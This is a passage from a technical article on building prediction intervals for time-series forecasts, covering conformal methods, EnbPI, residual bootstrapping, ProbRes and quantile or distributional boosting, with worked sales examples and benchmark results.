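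sktime's *ConformalIntervals*, as of version 0.21, use many more origins. The first training window is the larger of ten observations and 10% of the series, and the default method takes quantiles of signed errors separately for each horizon. For a 120-month series, the first model therefore trains on 12 months, which is too short to produce even one row if the table has twelve lags. Users with such models should set a longer initial window.

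The same page recommends tuning the model first and then calculating intervals for the tuned version, because repeating the tuning at every origin is slow. The errors may then be too small, as with any model selection on the same data. The page also describes an option called "empirical_residual", which adds and subtracts the (1 − coverage)/2 quantile of the absolute errors. For a 90% interval, that is the 5% quantile, which would give an interval containing only about 5% of outcomes, so either the description or the option is wrong.

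### What breaks in a single time series

The proof assumes that the new error is equally likely to have any rank. In a single time series, this assumption may fail for several reasons.

Forecast errors are often dependent, with large errors following large errors. If the last few months have been turbulent, the next error will probably be large compared with the backtest errors, and an interval based on a mostly calm period will be too narrow. In a calm spell, it will be too wide. The two effects can balance out over a long period, so dependence may harm conditional coverage more than marginal coverage.

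Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* that split conformal prediction loses little marginal coverage if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the dependence between observations fades quickly as the time between them grows. They also simulated several such series, with 300 observations each for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 50 times. Coverage was very close to the nominal 90%, even for a series with clustered volatility.

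In one experiment on drift, raising the mean by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period reduced coverage to about 84%, because the model was frozen and could not learn the new mean. Changes in volatility also affect coverage. If the standard deviation of normal errors rises by 20% after calibration, a 90% interval covers about 83% of outcomes. If volatility falls, the interval covers more than 90%.

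**Refitting.** The proof assumes that all errors come from one model, trained on separate data. When the planner refits at every origin, each error comes from a different model, and the new forecast comes from yet another. Wang and Girolimetto list repeated refitting, along with dependence and drift, as a possible violation of exchangeability. In a stable series with plenty of training data, the models will differ little, so refitting probably matters less than the planner's other problems.

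**Overlapping windows.** In the small table above, the surprise in month 8 produced an error of 11 at all three horizons. Within a single column, errors from neighbouring origins share most of their shocks. The 49 twelve-step errors in the 120-month example cover only five separate twelve-month periods. If shocks persist, the 49 errors may contain little more information than five independent ones, and five errors can guarantee at most 83% coverage. Non-overlapping windows would avoid the repetition, but a 99% interval for sales twelve months ahead would then require 99 years of backtests.

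One proposed remedy treats blocks of consecutive errors, instead of single errors, as exchangeable. In Stocker and colleagues' simulations, its intervals covered too few outcomes even on the stationary series, where the ordinary method worked.

Diaz-Martinez and colleagues warn that classic conformal methods can systematically undercover on time series. The simulations suggest that undercoverage depends mostly on whether the series' behaviour changes. But the simulations use one-step-ahead forecasts and 300 calibration errors, which is much more favourable than forecasting a year ahead with a few dozen overlapping errors.

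### Giving recent errors more weight

If old errors no longer represent the present, the planner can give them less weight. Barber and colleagues give past error *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which the planner must choose without looking at the data, and give the unknown new error a weight of 1. The half-width is the smallest value *q* for which the past errors no larger than *q* carry at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

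They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the errors before and after past error *i* and the new error are swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. If the errors are exchangeable, every *d*ᵢ is zero and the guarantee holds for any weights. Otherwise, the loss of coverage is small if errors with large *d*ᵢ have small weights.

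The bound applies to errors, not to the original data. This helps forecasters a lot because a good model's one-step errors can be close to exchangeable even when sales are strongly seasonal and autocorrelated.

A common choice is *w*ᵢ = ρ^age, where age is the number of steps since the error. Suppose the observations are independent. If their distribution changed abruptly *k* steps ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρ^*k*. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. If the distribution drifts gradually, the limit is 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ε is the largest change in distribution per step. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 points with ρ = 0.99 requires ε ≤ 0.0001. For normal data with a drifting mean, that is a shift of no more than a quarter of a standard deviation in 1,000 steps. These are worst-case limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

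Faster forgetting soon conflicts with the minimum number of errors. The total weight of the past errors must be at least 9 for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With weights of ρ^age, the total approaches ρ/(1 − ρ) as the history grows. This limit is 9 for ρ = 0.9, so no finite history is long enough for a 90% interval. With ρ = 0.95 and monthly data, the bound still allows a coverage loss of 29 percentage points two years after an abrupt change.

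Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on simulated data and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. They used linear regression and full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome instead of splitting the data. One version also gave recent observations more weight in the regression itself. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals, with average width in brackets.

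| Version | Two abrupt changes | Gradual drift | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) | 85.2% (0.565) |
| Weighted errors | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) | 89.0% (0.606) |
| Weighted errors and regression | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Shuffling the electricity records into random order brought the unweighted method's coverage to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. Weighting the errors removed most of the shortfall by widening the intervals. Weighting the regression as well made them narrower than the unweighted method's intervals, because the model then adapted to the changes. A planner whose intervals start missing too many outcomes should therefore check the training window as well as the calibration errors. The electricity test used prices and demand from the same half-hour as the outcome, so it wasn't quite a forecasting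 test.

Weights can't help with a change that has only just happened. Stocker and colleagues report that exponential weights kept coverage near 90% after a sudden shift in the mean, while coverage fell to 81% with a window of the last 50 errors. The difference is hard to explain because all the errors in both versions came from before the shift, so it is not good evidence that weighting protects against new breaks.

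### EnbPI

When the series is short, setting aside a calibration set leaves little data for training. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduced EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), which uses every training row for both fitting and calibration.

1. Draw random samples of the training rows, with replacement, and train a model on each. Xu and Xie find 20 to 50 models sufficient.
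2. For each row, average the forecasts of only those models that did not train on it, and subtract this average from the outcome. A sample leaves out any given row about 37% of the time, so with 25 models the average includes about nine.
3. Forecast the new value with the whole ensemble, and add quantiles of the stored errors. Xu and Xie use signed errors and divide the allowed misses between the two sides so that the interval is as narrow as possible.
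4. When new outcomes arrive, add their errors and drop the oldest ones. The models stay the same.

The method suits lag tables. The Python library tsbootstrap offers it for reduction-based learners. According to its documentation, the resampling must pick actual rows. Methods that generate artificial series from a fitted model leave out no rows for testing.

However, the errors in step 2 aren't true backtest errors, because the models that skipped a row have usually trained on later rows. In a lag table, the skipped row's target also appears as an input in the rows that follow it. If the series drifts, these errors are likely to be smaller than those of real forecasts until enough errors from new outcomes have replaced them.

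EnbPI does not need exchangeable data, but it does assume that the outcome equals an unknown function of the inputs plus an error. The errors must be independent and identically distributed or, in a weaker version, stationary with dependence that fades quickly enough. The learner must also converge to the true function as the training data grows. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), which proposes a successor called SPCI, calls these assumptions strong and notes that EnbPI's intervals can have problems when errors are dependent.

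With independent errors, Xu and Xie prove that coverage differs from the nominal level by at most

12√(log(16*T*)/*T*) + 4(*L* + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ),

where *T* is the number of training rows, δ limits the learner's distance from the true function, and *L* limits how concentrated the errors can be. With 1,000 rows, the first term alone is 1.18, so the bound allows any coverage at all. It takes almost a million rows to get that term down to 5 percentage points. The result is therefore reassuring about the long run but has no practical force for a monthly series. In their own simulations, coverage was close to the 95% target even with small training samples.

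The frozen ensemble is another limitation. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out that if the dynamics change a lot, the original model eventually stops describing the series. Updating the errors then widens the intervals around increasingly bad forecasts. In Stocker and colleagues' simulations, EnbPI still held about 90% coverage after the shift in the mean, but it had the widest intervals on the stationary series.

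### A benchmark on monthly sales

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight ways of building intervals, using more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries. The intervals targeted 90% coverage and extended 12 months ahead. The base forecaster was AutoARIMA, which automatically selects an ARIMA model for each series.

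| Method | How it sets the width | Reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step split conformal | Separate quantile of rolling errors for each horizon | Yes |
| ARIMA's own intervals | Formula with normal shocks | Yes |
| ACI | Adjusts after each hit or miss | Yes |
| AcMCP | Adjusts after hits and misses, and predicts errors | Yes |
| Global-CP | Pools errors from other series | Yes |
| Nixtla's conformal intervals | Errors from several backtest windows | No |
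| EnbPI | Errors of models that skipped each row | No |
| SPCI | Predicts error quantiles from recent errors | No, and lowest |

Sabashvili then ranked the methods by interval score, which combines width with a penalty for misses. Multi-step split conformal prediction, ACI and ARIMA's own intervals scored best and did not differ significantly from one another. On a larger collection of series, split conformal prediction ranked first, ARIMA's own intervals second and ACI third.

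This is encouraging for the plain backtest procedure, since the winning method is essentially the six steps above with absolute errors. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sabashvili used one library's AutoARIMA for split conformal prediction, ACI and AcMCP, and another's for the remaining methods. Different point forecasts may therefore explain some of the differences in scores, including the one between first and second place.

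Some of the failures may also come from settings, since Sabashvili kept the default parameters throughout. If Nixtla's conformal intervals ran with two windows, the default in MLForecast, low coverage would be expected. EnbPI pools its errors across all horizons, which is a disadvantage 12 months ahead, although Sabashvili suspects that its assumptions about dependence are the cause. Global-CP had the opposite problem of wide intervals. It was designed to contain all 12 months at once, so each month's interval had a nominal level of 99.2%, which made a poor width score almost inevitable.

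ARIMA's own intervals did better than the evidence on classical models would suggest. However, the reported coverage is averaged over 12 horizons and then over all series, so it could still be poor for some months or series.

Sabashvili deliberately left out neural networks and other complex forecasters, so the ranking may not hold for boosted trees on a lag table. Overfitting would also be a bigger problem with boosted trees for any method whose errors do not come from true forecasts. Xu and Xie tested their own method, EnbPI, on machine-learning models, including random forests and neural networks. They report that it kept its target coverage on solar and wind power data where competing methods sometimes failed to.

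Wang and Girolimetto's package allows a fairer comparison because it accepts point forecasts from any source and applies each interval method to the same stored errors. They used it on the Australian market operator's electricity price forecasts 15 to 60 minutes ahead for five regions. Overall coverage was generally close to the nominal level, but coverage over shorter periods varied between methods and horizons. A planner who forecasts with boosted trees could run the same comparison on their own backtest.

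## Simulating future paths by resampling errors

A backtest needs separate errors for every horizon, and long horizons have few of them. A planner with a recursive learner can instead use only the observed one-step errors, drawing from them repeatedly to simulate the future one month at a time. Statisticians call this the residual bootstrap.

1. Train the one-step model and store its one-step errors.
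2. Forecast next month.
3. Draw one of the stored errors at random and add it to the forecast. The sum is a simulated value for next month's sales.
4. Put that value into the lags as if it were data, forecast the following month, and add another random error. Continue to horizon H. This produces one path.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. For a 90% interval, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the simulated values at each horizon.

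The estimated 5% quantile is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 paths and about 2 points with 100, from the random draws alone.

The essential step is feeding each sum of forecast and resampled error back into the model. *pintervals* (2026) describes an R package that also resamples errors but only adds them to a finished forecast. Apart from sampling noise, that gives the same interval as taking the quantiles directly from the stored errors.

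### Three paths by hand

The nearest-neighbour rule for magazine sales has fitted residuals of zero, so every path simulated from them would be the same. To get useful errors, the planner can remove each row of the training table in turn and forecast its target from the closest remaining row. For month 3, with lags of 25 and 18, the closest remaining row is month 6, with lags of 24 and 20. Month 6's sales were 30, so the forecast for month 3 is 30 and the error is 27 − 30 = −3. The errors for the six rows are −3, 3, −11, 3, −3 and 11.

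The forecast for month 9 is 21. Three paths might then look like this:

| Path | First draw | Month 9 | Forecast for month 10 | Second draw | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 10 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 31 | 11 | 42 |
| 3 | 11 | 32 | 20 | −3 | 17 |

In path 1, the lags for month 10 are 31 and 10. The closest row is month 3, so the forecast is 27. In path 3, the lags are 31 and 32 and the closest row is month 5, so the forecast is 20.

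Plain recursion forecasts 31 for month 10. Across all 36 possible pairs of draws, the simulated forecasts average 28.5, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The one-step errors have a standard deviation of 6.8, so a month-10 interval with the one-step width would be about 14% too narrow.

Plain recursion applies the rule only to the forecast for month 9, whereas the simulation applies it to many possible values and then averages the results. The simulation also works for the curved rule *y*²/10. With a current value of 5, plain recursion gives 0.625 at the second step, but the true mean is 0.725. If the first error is equally likely to be −1.22, 0 or 1.22, it has mean 0 and variance 1, and the rule gives second-step values of 0.163, 0.625 and 1.387, which average 0.725. Adding the second error brings the variance to 1.255, close to the true 1.27.

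Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, compared the accuracy of plain recursion with that of averaging simulated paths. They generated 5,000 series of 400 observations from the rule 0.2 + log(0.5 + |*y*|) plus normal noise. Five steps ahead, plain recursion had a mean squared error of 1.63, even with the true parameters. The average of simulated paths had an error of 1.22, using parameters estimated from the data.

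The advantage nearly disappeared in another of their tests, in which the noise averaged 3 instead of 0. That noise keeps the series around 5, where the logarithmic curve is almost straight. The simulation therefore improves the point forecast only if the rule is noticeably curved in the range where the series moves, but it is useful for the interval either way.

### Fitted or predictive residuals

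Errors from left-out rows, like the six above, are called predictive residuals. They avoid most of the overfitting in fitted residuals, but the planner has to retrain the model once for each row. One-step backtest errors are true forecast errors, unlike predictive residuals and EnbPI's errors, but there are fewer of them.

Wu and Politis also subtract the average error from every stored error before drawing. Otherwise, any bias enters the path again at each step. The three backtest errors from the magazine example (3, −3 and 11) average 3.7, so a simulation that used them unchanged would add almost 4 copies a month to the forecasts on average. That addition is a useful correction if the learner forecasts too low, but three errors are far too few to tell.

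### Refitting on simulated histories

The simulation so far treats the fitted model as if it were the true one. To include estimation error, Wu and Politis also simulate the past:

1. Generate an artificial history of the same length as the real one from the fitted model and randomly drawn errors.
2. Retrain the model on the artificial history.
3. Replace the last few values of the artificial history with the real ones, so that the forecast starts from the present situation.
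4. Simulate one future with the original model, and forecast it with the retrained model (by averaging simulated paths).
5. Store the simulated outcome minus the forecast.
6. Repeat many times, and add the quantiles of the stored differences to the real forecast.

The original model represents the true process, and the retrained model represents the planner's estimate of it. The stored differences therefore include estimation error as well as future shocks. Politis calls an interval built this way a pertinent prediction interval.

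Wu and Politis tested the variants on seven nonlinear processes with one to three lags. They used series of 50, 100 and 400 observations, 5,000 repetitions, horizons of one to five steps and a nominal level of 95%. They assumed that the formula of each process was known and estimated only its parameters. In *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (Politis and Wu, 2023), they dropped this assumption for two one-lag processes. They used a kernel smoother instead, which averages past outcomes and gives more weight to those that followed similar values. This is closer to the situation of a planner using a machine-learning model.

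The table shows coverage five steps ahead with 50 observations, for three of the seven processes and both kernel examples. The last column comes from simulating with the true model.

| Process | Fitted residuals | Predictive residuals | Fitted, with refitting | Predictive, with refitting | True model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic curve | 93.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Switch at zero, three lags | 89.3% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
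| Flat, then rising curve | 85.3% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| Kernel, logarithmic curve | 90.7% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Kernel, sine curve with changing variance | 91.0% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

Using both improvements gave the best or nearly the best coverage in every row. If a planner can use only one, predictive residuals seem the better choice. They improved coverage more than refitting did in four of the five rows, and with 50 observations they require only 50 extra training runs, compared with the 1,000 refits that Wu and Politis used. Both improvements matter less for long series. With 400 observations, even the simplest version covered between 93.7% and 95.1% at five steps for all seven processes.

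The kernel results also depend on the bandwidth, which determines how similar a past value must be to count. The table uses half the standard bandwidth. With the standard one, the simplest version covered just under 89% in both kernel examples. A wide bandwidth flattens the estimated curve, and the recursion carries that bias from step to step.

Good coverage can require much wider intervals. Refitting with predictive residuals raised one-step coverage on the sine process from 84.4% to 93.4%, but the intervals were 39% wider than those from the true model. For the three-lag process in the table, they were 60% wider at five steps. With so little data, some refitted models are nearly unstable and produce extreme values. Wu and Politis reran the simulation when they found abnormal predictions, so their figures leave out some of the worst cases. All the processes had independent shocks and never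 changed, which makes these tests easier than most real forecasting.

### Blocks and similar forecasts

Drawing errors independently removes any relationship between consecutive ones. Besher and colleagues describe a remedy, the block bootstrap, in which each draw takes a run of consecutive values.

Suppose the forecast is always last month's sales, so the twelve-month error is the sum of twelve one-step errors. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.3, errors two months apart 0.09, and so on, a 90% interval from independent draws covers about 79% of outcomes twelve months ahead. Drawing blocks of three consecutive errors raises coverage to about 87%. Longer blocks would preserve more of the correlation, but a short history contains few distinct ones. Correlated errors are partly predictable, so it is often better to improve the learner first, for example with more lags.

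The size of the errors may also depend on the situation, in which case the planner can draw from errors made in similar circumstances. Besher and colleagues cite a 2016 method for solar radiation that sorts errors into bins by the variables that affect their variance.

skforecast, an open-source Python library for reduction-based learners, can sort errors by forecast level. The skforecast guide to probabilistic forecasting, for version 0.12.1, tests this on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The learner is a set of boosted trees with 48 lags, plus weather and calendar features. It forecasts 24 hours at a time for 45 days, with 250 simulated paths per forecast. The out-of-sample errors come from the preceding 77 days, using a model that did not train on them.

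| Errors drawn | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted residuals | 62.6% | 84 |
| Out-of-sample errors | 75.5% | 293 |
| Out-of-sample errors from ten bins by forecast level | 84.4% | 263 |

Fitted residuals, the default in that version, did badly. Using errors from the other 77 days made the intervals 3.5 times as wide, but much of the width was in the wrong places. At 2 a.m. on the first night, the forecast was 19 users and the interval ran from −8 to 203, because the simulation could add a rush-hour error to a night-time forecast. With bins, the interval was 6 to 68. On average, binning made the intervals narrower, and it also raised coverage.

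The example takes its out-of-sample errors from forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, but each step of the simulation should use a one-step error. Adding a many-hours-ahead error at every step counts some of the uncertainty twice, which may explain why the binned intervals covered more than 80%. A planner should instead run the backtest one step at a time.

In skforecast, `predict_bootstrapping` returns the simulated paths. Other functions turn them into intervals, chosen quantiles, or a fitted distribution such as the normal. The paths are worth keeping because they also preserve the dependence between months, which the planner needs for totals and for intervals that must contain every month at once.

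### ProbRes

Binning errors by forecast level doesn't help when the same forecast is more uncertain in some periods than in others. Share prices, for example, go through calm and turbulent spells. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, give a process in which each value has variance 1 + 0.5*y*², where *y* is the previous value. The overall variance is 2, but the variance of the next value is 1 after a 0 and 5.5 after a 3. A 90% interval based on a normal distribution with variance 2 would cover 98% of outcomes after a 0 and 68% after a 3.

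ProbRes adds a second model that forecasts the size of the errors:

1. Train the usual model and calculate its fitted residuals.
2. Square the residuals, take logarithms, and train a second model to forecast these values from their own past. Convert its forecasts back into a standard deviation, here called the volatility.
3. Divide each residual by its forecast volatility and store the results.
4. At each step of a simulated path, draw a stored value, multiply it by the volatility forecast for that step, and add it to the sales forecast. The resulting error becomes an input to the next volatility forecast, so a large shock makes further large shocks more likely.

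The logarithm biases the second model's volatility estimates, which are only about 53% of the true value when errors are normal. Dividing the residuals by these estimates makes them too large by the same factor, so the bias cancels when step 4 multiplies by the estimated volatility.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbRes with three neural forecasting models on daily exchange rates, daily returns of 15 industrial shares, and hourly electricity use. They compared it with the plain residual bootstrap, models trained to output quantiles, and a conformal correction of such quantiles. ProbRes had the best or joint-best score for the whole distribution in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It had the best interval score in seven cases, and the smallest gap between actual and nominal coverage in seven.

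ProbRes's gains over the plain bootstrap varied a lot between datasets. On exchange rates, coverage of the plain bootstrap's 90% intervals was off by 24 percentage points with one model and 37 with another, while ProbRes's was off by 5 and 4. On share returns, ProbRes improved the distribution score by only 1–2%, and the plain bootstrap had better coverage with two of the three models. The distribution score also improved by at most 1% on the two artificial series, even though Wang and colleagues designed them to have changing volatility. On the first artificial series, ProbRes's interval scores were 13–16% better, but with five repetitions the margins of error were larger than the differences. The results on the artificial series make it hard to tell how much of the gain on exchange rates comes from modelling volatility.

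ProbRes also draws fitted residuals, so overfitting by the main model can still make its intervals too narrow. Wang and colleagues describe it as robust to moderate shifts in the data, but their results are mixed. When they added 1% of the dataset's standard deviation to the future values, the distribution score barely changed for share returns but got about 50% worse for electricity with two of the three models. One possible reason is that the electricity dataset combines customers of very different sizes, so a shift that is tiny for a factory may be large for a household.

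The extra training takes little computation, since a small neural network was enough to model the volatility of a single series. For several related series, each draw in the simulation takes the errors of all the series from the same date. A planner with many magazines could use this method to preserve the effect of a bad month that hits all of them.

### Where the simulation fails

The simulation assumes that the one-step rule is right at every step. If the learner misses a slow change in sales, its one-step errors may look small even when its twelve-month forecasts are far off. Simulated paths don't include such mistakes, although twelve-month backtest errors do. The simulation also cannot produce a kind of shock that is absent from the stored errors.

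**Paths outside the training range.** A random error can push a path outside the range of the training data. Nearest-neighbour rules and decision trees then return values from the edge of that data. The magazine rule's forecasts always lie between 20 and 31, and its errors between −11 and 11, so no simulated month can fall outside 9 to 42 at any horizon, even if real sales are drifting upwards.

Other learners can have the opposite problem, with simulated paths that grow without limit. Under the rule *y*²/10, a path that reaches 12 goes on to 14.4, 20.7 and 43, even without further shocks. Politis and Wu found that their kernel estimates were accurate only where data were dense, and that the large residuals from sparse regions spoiled later steps. They capped the estimated mean at five times the largest absolute value in the data and replaced invalid values with the sample mean or median.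 These fixes keep the simulation running but also affect its most extreme quantiles, so a planner who needs a 99% interval should check how many paths they changed.

**Unknown features.** A learner that uses temperature or a competitor's price needs their future values. The skforecast example uses the actual weather from the test period, so its intervals leave out weather-forecast uncertainty. A planner could include this uncertainty by simulating the features too, or by running each path with a different weather scenario. Features known in advance, such as holidays, don't cause this problem.

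**Running time.** Simulating a thousand paths over twelve months takes 12,000 one-step forecasts per magazine, or 120 million for 10,000 magazines. The computer can process all the paths for one month together, but it has to finish each month before starting the next.

Refitting takes far more computation. Forecasting five months of one series with 1,000 refits and 1,000 paths per refitted model requires over 5 million one-step forecasts. Wu and Politis ran their simulations on 30 processors, and for the kernel smoother they used only 500 refits and 100 paths.

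*Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same procedure to neural networks, which are slower to train. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) saves time by starting each refit from the network trained on the real data and continuing for only 10 or 20 passes through the resampled data. It measures uncertainty about expected returns this way, so a planner would still have to add the future shocks.

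## Training the learner to output quantiles or a distribution

A planner can train the learner to return quantiles directly, instead of using backtest errors or simulated paths to add uncertainty estimates to a finished point forecast. The width of the prediction interval can then depend on the month, the price or any other input, but the learner needs a different training loss.

### The pinball loss

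A learner trained on squared error estimates the average outcome. To estimate a quantile, it uses the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is

τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

With τ = 0.9, a forecast of 100 has a pinball loss of 9 if the outcome is 110 and 1 if it is 90. The loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss lies well above the middle of the distribution.

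Differentiation shows exactly where. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the outcome falls below *q*. Raising *q* by one small unit costs 1 − τ if the outcome is below *q* and saves τ if it is above. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ)*F*(*q*) − τ(1 − *F*(*q*)) = *F*(*q*) − τ.

This derivative is negative when *F*(*q*) < τ and positive when *F*(*q*) > τ, so the expected loss is lowest at the τ-quantile, where *F*(*q*) = τ.

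The magazine planner already faces this loss. A missing copy costs $1.40 in lost profit and a leftover costs 10 cents, which is $1.50 times the pinball loss at τ = 0.933. Training at that level minimises the planner's own costs. (Forecasters also use the pinball loss to score finished forecasts.)

### Quantile regression with boosted trees

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, and each new tree corrects the current forecasts in the direction that reduces the loss. With the pinball loss at τ = 0.9, each row whose outcome is above its forecast pulls the forecast up with a force of 0.9, and each row whose outcome is below pulls it down with a force of 0.1, however far the outcome is from the forecast. If 100 similar rows have the same forecast and 20 outcomes are above it, the upward pull is 18 and the downward pull is 8, so the forecast rises. The forces balance at 9 each when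 10 outcomes are above the forecast.

LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, offers this loss as a setting. Under the direct strategy, the planner trains one model for each horizon and each quantile. A 90% interval for each of the next twelve months takes 24 models, 12 for the 5% quantile and 12 for the 95% quantile. Each model trains on outcomes at its own horizon, so its quantiles reflect all the shocks that build up until then.

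The learner can still overfit the quantiles. If a tree grows until each leaf (a final group of rows) holds only one row, all the quantiles in a leaf are the same number, so the interval has zero width.

Quantiles predicted by separately trained models can cross. For one month, the models might return a 50% quantile of 510 copies and a 90% quantile of 505, which is impossible because a 90% quantile can't be lower than the 50% quantile. The usual fix is to sort the outputs, so that 505 becomes the 50% quantile and 510 the 90% quantile. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

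Sorting crossed quantile forecasts always lowers their total pinball loss. Swapping two crossed forecasts reduces the sum of their losses by the gap between their levels times the gap between the forecasts, whatever the outcome. If the levels are 0.4 apart and the forecasts are 5 apart, the loss falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2. But frequent crossing is a sign that the models are noisy, and sorting leaves most of that noise in place.

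**Extreme quantiles.** Extreme quantiles are harder to estimate than the median because few rows fall in the tails. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 80 copies and the table has 1,000 comparable rows. Only about ten rows lie above the 99% quantile. The standard error is about 3 copies for the estimated median, 4 for the 90% quantile and 9 for the 99% quantile. Most monthly series have far fewer than 1,000 comparable rows.

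Trees add their own bias, because a leaf cannot return a quantile above its largest outcome. If a leaf has 20 rows, a new outcome exchangeable with them exceeds the largest with probability 1/21, or nearly 5%, so it exceeds the leaf's "99%" quantile at least that often.

### Why quantiles cannot be fed back

The recursive strategy fails if it feeds back quantiles. Suppose each month's sales equal last month's plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% quantile for the first month is 12.8 copies above the current value. If the planner feeds that value back in and asks for the 90% quantile again, the result is 25.6 above the current value instead of the correct 18.1. After twelve months, the recursion gives 154 instead of 44. It has added up twelve shocks in a row that are each at their own 90% quantile, which is far rarer than one outcome in ten.

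Feeding back the median instead makes the intervals too narrow. Each forecast uses the median as if it were known sales and adds only one month of uncertainty to it, so a nominal 80% interval covers about 29% of outcomes at month twelve.

The planner has to simulate paths instead, as with resampled errors, but each month's value is now the quantile at a random level between 0 and 1. Because any level can be drawn, the planner needs a dense set of levels, a way to interpolate between them, and a rule for the tails. If the outermost levels are 5% and 95%, a tenth of all draws fall outside them, and over twelve months about 72% of paths include at least one such draw, so the tail rule affects even quantiles that aren't extreme.

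Sampling is simpler when the one-step forecast is a complete distribution. In *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021) drew a day's sales from a negative binomial distribution (a distribution for counts whose variance exceeds their mean), updated the level of the series, and then drew the next day's sales. They simulated 10,000 paths this way and found little gain from more.

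Another option is to avoid recursion. Sousa, Tomé and Moreira (2022), in *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting*, use the multi-output strategy to obtain quantiles for all horizons at once. Like direct models, this strategy gives no probabilities for the path as a whole.

### Quantile regression forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of rows. Each tree forecasts by placing the new row in a leaf and returning the average of the training outcomes there. A quantile regression forest, which Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2006, keeps the individual outcomes instead of averaging them.

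Suppose three trees place next month in leaves with past sales of 24, 27 and 30; 27, 30 and 31; and 20, 27 and 30. An ordinary forest returns the average, 27.3. A quantile forest pools the nine values and takes whichever quantile the planner wants, such as 30 for the 80% quantile. One forest can give every quantile, and the quantiles can't cross because they come from the same pool. Like other tree forecasts, these quantiles can't exceed the highest sales in the training data.

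Amazon used such forests in the early 2010s to forecast demand for products with little or no sales history, according to *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021). When a tree needed a missing input, the forecast stopped partway down the tree, at a node with many more training rows than a leaf. Pooling all the rows would then have given the most weight to the trees that had applied the fewest rules, so Amazon's researchers drew the same number of outcomes from each tree before pooling.

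The Level Set Forecaster is a variant that works with any point forecaster. It groups training rows that received similar forecasts and takes quantiles of the actual outcomes in each group. This is similar to binning errors by forecast level and sampling from each bin. It needs no new model, but it relies on forecasts for rows used in training, so overfitting can make the outcomes within each group look too similar.

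### Boosting the parameters of a distribution

The planner can also choose a family of distributions and train the learner to estimate its parameters. NGBoost (natural gradient boosting) does this with trees. For a normal distribution, it estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each row, usually by minimising the logarithmic score. Apart from a constant, this score is

log σ + (*y* − μ)²/(2σ²),

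where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

Suppose the mean is 500 copies and a lower score is better. If sales are 560, a standard deviation of 20 scores 7.5 and one of 60 scores 4.6, so the larger standard deviation is better. If sales are 505, the scores are 3.0 and 4.1, so the smaller one is better. Training therefore raises the standard deviation for the kinds of month when forecasts miss by a lot. The "natural" gradient corrects each step so that it doesn't depend on whether the software stores the spread as a standard deviation, a variance or a logarithm.

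When the learner outputs a two-parameter distribution, those parameters determine every quantile, including levels far beyond the data. The quantiles never cross, and sampling future paths is easy. The CatBoost library has a related mode that estimates a mean and a variance. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) describes a design for large retailers that needs less computation. It forecasts each product's total sales, divides the forecast among stores, and then applies an assumed distribution.

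All of these depend on the chosen shape. Bruninx and colleagues applied NGBoost with a normal distribution to Belgian offshore wind farms. When the wind was barely strong enough to turn the turbines, its intervals included negative power, and its average score for the whole distribution was about twice as bad as that of quantile regression with a conformal correction. A planner whose magazine sells zero, one or two copies a day would have the same problem with a normal distribution, so a distribution for counts would be a better choice.

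### Diffusion and flow models

Tree-based generative models don't require choosing the distribution's shape in advance. *Treeffuser* (Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues, 2024) adapts diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to tabular data.

1. Copy each training row several times and add random noise of varying strength to its outcome.
2. Train boosted trees to estimate the added noise from the noisy outcome, the noise level and the row's inputs.
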